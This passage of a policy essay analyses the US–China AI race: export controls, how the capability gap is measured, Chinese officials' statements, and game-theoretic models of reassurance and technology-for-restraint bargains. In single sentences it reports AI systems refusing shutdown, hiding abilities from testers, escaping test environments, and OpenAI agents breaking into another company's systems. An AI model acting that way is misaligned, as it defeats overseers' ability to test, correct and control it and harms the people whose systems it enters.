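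| Let developers train on copyrighted work | Gives American models more data | AI developers gain, copyright owners may lose |

In the dispute over chips, Tarun Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated export controls are driving other countries to replace American technology, which gives Chinese suppliers an opening.

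The two sides may both be sincere, since people can agree that there is a race and disagree about how to win it. But a government that believes in a race can infer very little from that belief about what to do, which leaves plenty of room for lobbyists. In most rows of the table, the companies that gain are also among those that make the argument.

Chip controls and deregulation also affect safety differently. Both are meant to widen the American lead, but chip controls do it by slowing China, so American developers need not give up any precautions. Deregulation does it by speeding up American developers, partly at the expense of precaution. If Washington learned that China was further behind than it had thought, the case for both would weaken, but only ending deregulation would directly raise the level of safety among American developers. According to Semafor, Amodei supports chip controls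 along with safety research and transparency rules, so he does not treat the race as a reason to avoid regulation.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of this combination answer critics that the contest is real, regardless of who profits from saying so. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Schmidt's commission wanted the government to prepare for such a contest. Aschenbrenner argued that only a country with a comfortable lead can safely slow down when its systems become dangerous.

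Amodei has held a similar view since at least January 2025, when he told the incoming administration that it could establish a "historic advantage" for the free world through faster development and strong export controls (Amodei (2025)). Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones in some respects at a lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called many claims about its threat to American leadership greatly overstated, but thought the controls had become even more important. So he was not relying on the most alarming estimate of China's progress. Anthropic sells AI models and would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

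Formal models support part of the argument. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. Chip controls that widened the gap would therefore make the leader more careful, provided they did not also lead the laggard to gamble or increase hostility between the two sides.

This works only if the leader knows how far ahead it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what a government would need to find out, including how good China's chips are, how many it can make and how many it smuggles in. The available measures seem to conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese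 models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Both could be true if China gets more out of its chips or copies American methods quickly, but then the lead in chips would give the United States less time than it seems to.

If the lead is as long as the first figure suggests, ordinary safety rules hardly threaten it. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1–2%. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, a 2% loss is worth about three to six days. A six-month slowdown, however, would use up between a quarter and half of the lead. Opponents of regulation therefore have a stronger case against a long pause by one country than against testing or reporting.

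Abiri goes further and argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules, so the finding may not apply to AI. His argument that technological leads disappear within months undermines the hope of a lasting advantage, but someone who expects the first months of superintelligence to be decisive would see it as a reason to hurry.

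A company can also use a lead to slow down only if the lead is its own. The United States may be a year ahead of China while its leading company is only weeks ahead of an American rival. If that company paused for three months, it would lose its place long before China caught up. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei tries to address this in his September proposal through coordination, first among AI companies in democratic countries and then globally. He does not want companies to stop training models, and he would limit the slowdown so that democracies stay ahead of China.

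In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues. He asks what a lead in AI consists of, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it. Supporters of racing can answer that even a modest advantage in cyberattacks or weapons design would be dangerous in the wrong hands. That is a good argument for staying ahead, but it doesn't justify giving up precautions to widen the lead.

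September 2026 was an early test of whether American leaders would give up some of their lead for safety. Trump said that the United States was ahead and gave that as his reason for not slowing down, although on Aschenbrenner's reasoning the lead should have made slowing down easier. Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. Amodei said that Anthropic would let outside evaluators report incidents and track its safety practices whatever other companies did. That probably delays Anthropic very little, so it does not show whether the company would give up months of its lead while its American rivals kept going.

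## What is known of China's aims, speed and reactions

Americans who describe a race with China usually claim both that the Chinese government wants to build superintelligence first and that it is close to doing so. Either claim could be true without the other. China might have excellent laboratories but leaders who mainly want productive factories. Or its leaders might want to dominate the world, even though its laboratories are years away from making that possible.

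### Factories or superintelligence

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though what the percentage measures is not entirely clear. In January 2026, Beijing added targets for 2027 that include 1,000 industrial agents and 1,000 companies to serve as examples of how to use them. According to the Foreign Policy article that Minval summarises, Beijing judges its progress by how widely AI spreads, at home and abroad. The article also reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined.

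Official speeches fit this picture. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should help drive common prosperity and common security, according to *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原 [Qingyuan], 2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. But Xi was speaking at an international conference, where a leader who wanted to dominate other countries would be unlikely to say so.

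A Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese summary of work by the analyst firm RedMonk. American technology companies have committed more than $500 billion a year to AI, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, so the fund equals about six days of their spending. The comparison leaves out private Chinese investment and any secret state spending.

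The same opinion article argues that China's AI industry is commercial and fiercely competitive, and that Washington mistakes it for a single state-directed effort. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue by installing AI for businesses, and MiniMax earns roughly 70% by selling access to its models abroad. Some Chinese scholars also doubt that American-style spending pays off. One of them, Jiang Yuhao, argues that AI has raised productivity mainly within the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

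Chinese companies nevertheless say they want more than better factories. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and set out a roadmap to superintelligence whose last stage is AI that improves itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, although he was also promoting Alibaba's cloud computing.

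Other analysts see a larger role for the state in this. According to @IT, RedMonk describes China as pursuing AI hegemony by 2030, partly through freely downloadable models. That goes further than the State Council's 2017 goal of making the country a world leader. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) likewise treats the free models as a way to capture markets and gain geopolitical influence, and cites reports that DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion.

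These facts support the claim that Chinese companies want to build extremely capable AI and that the state wants to lead in an important technology. They are weak evidence that the state is racing to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate everyone else. Nobody would treat OpenAI's 2015 announcement that it aimed to build human-level AI as evidence of a plan by the Obama administration.

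A better argument for American worry holds whatever Beijing wants. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, and argues that superhuman AI programmers would give whoever controls them a huge strategic advantage. A company that sells coding assistants could build such programmers for profit, and its government could take an interest later.

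Chinese AI can be dangerous even if China focuses on adoption. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. Developers then downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and within days one had posted a version without its safeguards, according to Minval. American officials who stopped expecting a Chinese bid for dominance would still have to worry about this kind of misuse, but building American models faster would do little to prevent it.

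### What a secret programme would need

Public plans and company accounts cannot rule out a secret programme, but such a programme would need chips, electricity and people. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Both estimates are speculative. A training run as large as Grok 4's would need about 160,000 chips for three months if each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A site with that many chips like Nvidia's H100 would draw more than 200 megawatts.

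Foreign intelligence services could probably find a new site of that size and trace some of the chips. They might also notice which scientists had stopped publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American journals. Missing papers would be a weaker clue now, since AI companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons.

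A programme inside an existing company would be much harder to detect. Alibaba's data centres already hold large numbers of chips, so covert work there would not need a new site. According to The Cipher Brief, the government reviews models before their public release, so it may not need its own laboratory to learn what the best Chinese models can do.

Finding nothing is therefore much stronger evidence against a separate crash programme than against one hidden in a company. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst gives each a 20% chance of existing. If a search has an 80% chance of finding a separate programme, finding nothing lowers the probability that it exists to about 5%. If a search has only a 20% chance of finding a programme hidden in a company, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 17%. A government that searched for a Chinese Manhattan Project and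 found none should worry much less about one, but only slightly less about covert work at Alibaba.

### How far behind China is

In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and Stanford University's AI Index declared that the performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). As a column in Global Times notes, the figure comes from an arena-type leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers and a formula turns the votes into scores. Leading models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage is among the least informative estimates of China's speed because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

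Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. According to Stanford's index, however, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025.

They disagree partly because Epoch AI takes account of how hard each test is. Its index estimates a single capability c for each model, and a difficulty d and slope a for each test, so that the predicted score is

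1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

The same difference in capability produces scores of 95% and 98% on an easy test and 20% and 40% on a hard test with the same slope. People voting on everyday questions may therefore see little difference between two models that are far apart on research mathematics.

Estimates of how far China trails the US depend on the index used, even for one model on one date. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated that it was about 1.5 months behind the best American models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, where agents and short coding tasks count heavily. Preliminary results on Epoch AI's index put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the first index but never on the second.

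Most estimates also measure the gap backwards, as the time since an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. For planning, a government would find it more useful to know how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. This forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking one because, by this index, American models have been improving faster than Chinese ones.

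Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. He uses a fixed version of one index so that changes in the tests do not distort the trend. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December 2026, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. It grows by one day every day until one does, and then drops suddenly. Raschka's comparison is also not strictly between countries, since some of the open-weight models he tracks are American.

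Developers can also train their models for well-known tests, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Anyone who relies on public tests may therefore think a rival is closer than it is.

| Measure | Gap | What a rival might conclude |
|---|---|---|
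| Arena votes in Stanford's index, March 2026 | 2.7% | The two countries are level |
| Raschka's comparison of open and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days | A single release could close the gap |
| Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months | The American lead is modest but lasting |
| scaling01's forecast for matching Mythos Preview | 11 months | The leader has most of a year |

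All of these measures depend on release dates, so they miss models that companies have but haven't released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back still better models in the summer of 2026. This creates a problem for safety, because if an American company tests a model for two more months before release, its Chinese rivals appear two months closer, and people could then use the narrower gap to argue for less testing.

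The measures also don't account for how many copies of a model each country can run. Mozilla, which promotes open models, put the gap between open and closed ones at 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But the best open models need many expensive chips, and the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the top open model. If the contest depended on running millions of agents at once, the American lead in computing power could matter more than a few months' difference in quality.

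Donald Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was about a year ahead, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI* (2026). That lead is longer than any of the backward-looking estimates above but close to the forecast for Mythos Preview. The Cipher Brief puts the lead at two to three months, which fits the Artificial Analysis index but not Epoch AI's. So American leaders are probably not making as large an error about public models as the missile gap was. They can still choose from a wide range of defensible estimates, and in most formal models a developer that thinks it is level with its rival has more reason to cut precautions than one that is a year ahead.

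### American words and American chips

The best evidence that China reacts to the United States concerns military AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Interest was minimal until 2015, then grew quickly after three American developments: the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy for staying ahead through new technology, the victories of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over leading Go players, and two White House reports on AI in 2016.

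The Chinese authors often wrote that their country was behind and had to catch up. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, warned that a country that fell behind in intelligent warfare might never recover, because a war might leave it no time to do so. The articles show considerable admiration for American AI and little of the confidence expected by Americans who think China has already won.

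Many Chinese strategists saw the 2016 White House reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. Some analysts think the State Council's July 2017 plan, which helped start American fears of losing a race, closely resembled those reports. Each side may therefore have been alarmed partly by a document that borrowed from, or responded to, one of its own. But China already had AI initiatives before 2016, so the American reports may have affected the plan's timing and form more than whether China produced one.

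This supports only part of the claim that talk starts races. The Third Offset strategy was an announcement backed by a military programme, AlphaGo was a demonstration of ability, and the White House reports were plans for research. None of them was mainly a warning that China was racing. The 140 articles are also a skewed sample, because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. A few authors did urge caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI because of exaggerated hopes could bring confusion and disorder to the armed forces.

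Unlike speeches, export controls change what a Chinese company can buy, whatever it believes about American motives. In 2023, after Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu predicted that sanctions would lead to a rebirth of the Chinese chip industry, though Huawei makes such chips and stood to gain. Zhipu later trained its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. China had wanted to replace foreign chips since at least 2015, but the controls gave companies that might have preferred Nvidia a strong reason to switch.

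China's push to make its own chips is therefore mostly a reaction to policy, although rhetoric helped produce that policy. It concerns industrial strategy rather than safety. No published evidence shows a Chinese developer shortening its tests because of anything an American said or did, and Zhipu's two-week delay shows that at least one developer sometimes slows down.

Rhetoric has had a clearer effect on the debate over AI safety. When Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state-run China Daily called their appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The editorials had some basis, since Amodei wanted democracies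 to stay ahead and Washington to keep its chip restrictions. Combining a call for caution with a plan to hold China back gives Beijing a reason to distrust both.

### What Chinese officials say about the danger

Chinese officials have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. According to The Straits Times, a government-backed safety framework first mentioned it in September 2024, saying that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

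TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), that September. It warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

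But the framework also makes AI innovation and development "the first priority". The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is guidance, not law, although regulators could use it as a standard for judging companies. A company that read it carefully could conclude that Beijing wants better safeguards without slowing development.

Qingyuan's November 2026 essay in *Qiushi* goes further, saying that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

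The warning takes up one sentence in a long discussion of unequal access, conflicting rules and American policy, and the essay does not call for a slowdown. Qingyuan blames export controls for falling trust between great powers and says this has made it harder to cooperate on military AI and risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

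Other officials put different dangers first. In a September 2026 essay on AI, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was most concerned that deepfakes and influence operations could destabilise society, followed by cyberattacks, according to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*. The essay did not mention human extinction. These priorities are unsurprising for a security minister, but they suggest that *Qiushi*'s warning does not represent everyone in the leadership.

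Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from the United States and China and found that some experts in each country were already worried about intelligence explosions and loss of control. A Chinese standard from 2024 told companies to be cautious about models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection cannot show how common these concerns were.

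Part of the misunderstanding may come from the Chinese term *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls among the *anquan* risks built into AI systems, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* argues that Americans mostly fear AI escaping human control, while Beijing fears AI disrupting political and social order and counts American technology controls among the threats. An American negotiator who offered to discuss "AI safety" but not chips might therefore seem to be leaving out part of the subject.

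Beijing publicly recognizes that advanced AI poses dangers. It is still unclear how much Chinese leaders would slow AI development to reduce them, and the strategic game between China and the United States depends on how much they would.

### What China may get wrong about the United States

Chinese commentators may also exaggerate American unity. The editorials of September 2026 treated the call for a slowdown as part of an American plan to hold China back, but Trump rejected the call within a day. If the companies and the government had been working together, he would have had little reason to reject the call publicly. China's leaders may understand these divisions better than its editorial writers do.

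Later that month, Trump accused China of using caution about AI to catch up, much as Chinese state media had accused the United States of using it to stay ahead. After talking with Xi about AI in Washington, he said that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* (2026). Both suspicions could be partly right. But if each government expects the other to use safety proposals to gain an advantage, it will distrust even a sincere one.

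The Global Times columnist, who directs a research institute at Fudan University, sees the 2.7% figure and American complaints about copying as signs that the United States is a declining power that secretly expects to lose. Many Americans do think China is ahead, but Trump's statements in September suggest overconfidence more than hidden panic. A Chinese official who accepted the columnist's view might expect Washington to become more desperate as the gap closed, and prepare for harsher measures than Washington was planning.

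Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, is more worried about accidents. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that talk of a race leads each side to see the other's precautions as offensive moves, and that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so the danger is no longer hypothetical. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that nobody in the United States had ordered the attack. In September 2026, Chen wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

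## Whether a rival's beliefs can be corrected

A rival usually learns little from a government's promise to be careful, because a government that plans to race would make the same promise. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington prefers caution. If Washington would promise restraint either way, hearing the promise gives Beijing no reason to change its estimate.

Talk can sometimes correct a rival's beliefs. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments that mostly want to match their rival can say so and be believed, and a joint statement can help two governments settle on caution if they already trust each other. When distrust is high, though, a cautious government has to make a sacrifice that a government intent on racing would refuse to make.

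### A gesture that a racer cannot afford

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other through such gestures if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of his model. The two sides first make a fairly small choice, see what the other did, and then choose again with more at stake.

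In this example, two AI developers are each either a cautious type or a racer. When its rival shows restraint, a cautious type prefers to match it and a racer prefers to exploit it. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the second round, in the same proportions as the paper's.

| Outcome for one developer | Cautious type | Racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 20 | 10 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 10 | 20 |
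| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −10 | −10 |

With these payoffs, a cautious developer holds back only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will too. If each side thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cautious, and they play only one round, both race.

Suppose a first round is added with payoffs half as large, such as a choice about whether to delay one minor release, and each side would treat holding back as proof of caution. A cautious developer that holds back has a 20% chance of gaining 10 now and 20 later, and an 80% chance of losing 5 to a racer, for an average of 2. Racing at once would bring it only 1, so it holds back. A racer would not do the same, because it gets 2 by racing at once and only 1 by pretending to be cautious. If it pretended, it would probably lose 5 to another racer, and it would gain less from mutual restraint than a cautious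 developer would.

The gesture fails if the first round is too small or too large.

| Size of the first round compared with the second | Cautious type: holds back / races | Racer: holds back / races | Who makes the gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 / 0.2 | 3.4 / 0.4 | Both, so it proves nothing |
| 50% | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | Only the cautious type |
| 100% | 0 / 2 | −2 / 4 | Neither |

In Kydd's model, a gesture works only if the first round is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times the size of the second, where t is the initial chance that a rival is cautious and is below one half. Some gesture that works therefore always exists, however deep the distrust, but the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. At 20% trust it runs from 40% to 67% of the second round, and at 5% trust from 10% to 11%. Two governments that barely trust each other would have to know each other's payoffs implausibly well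 to choose a gesture within that range. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone races in both rounds.

In the example, seeing the gesture should raise a developer's trust from 20% to 100%. Real gestures are less conclusive. If cautious developers make one 90% of the time and racers fake it 15% of the time, the new level of trust is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 60%

That is above the 50% needed for caution. If racers fake the gesture 45% of the time, trust rises only to 33% and the developer still races. If a developer fails to make an expected gesture, its rival's trust falls, to about 3% with the first set of numbers.

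Yoder and Haynes tried the game on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. As the model predicts, gestures were more informative when the first-round stakes were larger relative to the second. Cautious players made fewer than 60% of the gestures when first-round stakes were a fifth the size of second-round stakes, and nearly 85% when they were twice the size. But trust was much harder to build than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being cautious, pairs of cautious players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even with mid-range first-round stakes.

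Those players knew the payoffs and odds. Restraint is harder to interpret outside the laboratory, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A rising country may behave well only because it is still weak, or because it wants to be left alone until it is strong. An American official who sees a Chinese company releasing models slowly cannot easily tell whether it is careful, short of chips or biding its time. Restraint by the leading country is less ambiguous, but it can put even an honest government at a disadvantage because it also helps other rivals catch up.

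### What each method could show

The main proposals for AI would correct different beliefs. Some would also reveal how close the race is, and in several formal models, revealing this can raise the risk if the gap is narrow.

| Method | Belief it could correct | How to fake it | Does it reveal a narrow gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test results | How capable a rival's models are and how carefully it tests them | Train for the test, or leave out the best model | Yes |
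| Published safety frameworks | How dangerous the rival thinks AI is | Write rules and ignore them | Hardly |
| Counts of chips and data centres | Whether a large secret programme exists | Hide it among commercial work, or rent chips abroad | Partly, since chips show capacity but not skill |
| Inspections | Whether the rival is keeping an agreement | Move the work to another site | Yes, if inspectors report what the models can do |
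| Incident notification | Whether a harmful act was an accident | Stay silent, or call an attack an accident | Sometimes, since an accident can show what a system can do |
| Shared safety research | Whether the rival takes the danger seriously | Share only old or useless results | A little |
| One-sided restraint | Whether the rival will give something up for safety | Give up something worthless, or continue in secret | Often, since proof of the sacrifice shows what the rival could have done |

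A safety framework is weak evidence of what a company will do if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's promise to pause, for example, lasted until February 2026. A framework is stronger evidence if the company would be fined for breaking it, or if an outside evaluator could publish the breach. This is because a company that intends to race would be reluctant to accept these penalties, while one that intends to follow its own rules would seldom face them.

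Inspections could in principle correct a belief about a rival's intentions without disclosing the gap between the two sides. An inspector might report only that a developer had stayed below an agreed limit on training, and keep the test scores confidential. This would work best if the limit were the same for both sides and well below what either could do, because a report that a developer had stopped just short of a demanding limit would reveal how capable it was. Governments would still press for the scores, since knowing a rival's speed is useful whatever its intentions.

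Sharing safety research is a poor way to build trust. The sender gives up little by sharing most of it, so a racer might share it too, especially if checking it would take up the recipient's time. Sharing research that also makes models more capable would be more convincing, but it would help the rival catch up. Safety research is still worth sharing because it can prevent accidents even when it doesn't reassure anyone.

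One-sided restraint can reassure rivals only if they know about it, but telling them can also make them hurry. If Anthropic had announced in 2022 that it was withholding an early version of Claude, OpenAI would have learned that a rival had a working chatbot and might have hurried anyway.

### Technology in return for restraint

An agreement might work even if neither side trusts the other's intentions. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. In the AI version, a laggard would stop trying to build transformative AI, and the leader would share some of its less advanced discoveries.

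In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes an accident that hurts both states. Nobody knows how many discoveries transformative AI will require. Under the bargain, the leader does all the research and gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends and both states do what they would have done without it, which is often to race.

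Whether the bargain holds depends on how much the states gain from ordinary AI advances. If the gain is small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a deal. If it is very large, the states race however large the gap between them. In between, when winning matters a great deal, the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to win, and with a lead of three or more, the leader is too confident of victory to keep sharing.

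Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach, which is unusual among race models. In the same example, the harm from losing is four times the benefit from winning. If the two were equal, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would refuse to share, whatever the size of the gap.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology sometimes stops a laggard from racing when paying it would not. A laggard that accepts money and stops research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The laggard foresees this, so it refuses the money and races. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to threaten to race again.

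The bargain can also survive without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager studied a laggard that can do research in secret and, separately, a leader that can hide its discoveries, and found that the bargain holds under some conditions in both cases. Secret research costs money and may cause an accident that exposes it, so it may not be worthwhile if transformative AI is far off. Stafford and Trager also argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would probably notice, but this argument is weaker for a company that already has thousands of engineers and chips.

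Both states in the model know the size of the gap. If the laggard instead thought the leader was one discovery ahead when the true lead was two, it would turn down a bargain it would otherwise accept. Correcting that belief would help prevent a race, even though the laggard would learn that the leader is further ahead than it thought.

A similar bargain would be harder for the United States and China than it was for most countries that joined the nuclear treaty. Many of those countries were far from having a bomb, and some had a superpower's protection. China would have to accept staying permanently behind its main rival in a technology it hopes to lead. The United States also restricts what China can buy rather than sharing its technology. And if Chinese companies can learn from American models without permission, as three US agencies alleged in September 2026 and Beijing denied, China has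 less reason to accept limits in exchange for that knowledge.

Evidence from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is mixed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. A similar bargain over AI could also give the laggard a better starting point if it later decided to race.

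### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have so far tried much more modest steps. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed on new AI safety talks when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. However, The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue there but did not formalise it.

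On 20 September, after meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed. The United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. By the next day, however, both governments had announced the dialogue and an incident channel. According to both the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and the White House account, in ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), another round was expected by the end of November.

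The channel could correct one dangerous belief, that an accident was a deliberate attack, but only if someone knows about the accident first. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. They add that the main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised centre of this kind.

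A lack of warnings on the channel would be weak reassurance, because incidents could go unreported. If, for illustration, companies told their own government about 30% of serious incidents and the government passed on half of those, the other country would hear about only 15%. A warning would be most reassuring if it disclosed an incident the other country would not have discovered, because the sender would be admitting a failure it could have hidden.

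In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

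Talks can also reveal the capability gap. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible about their best models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according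 to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is consistent with Bessent's account but less specific.

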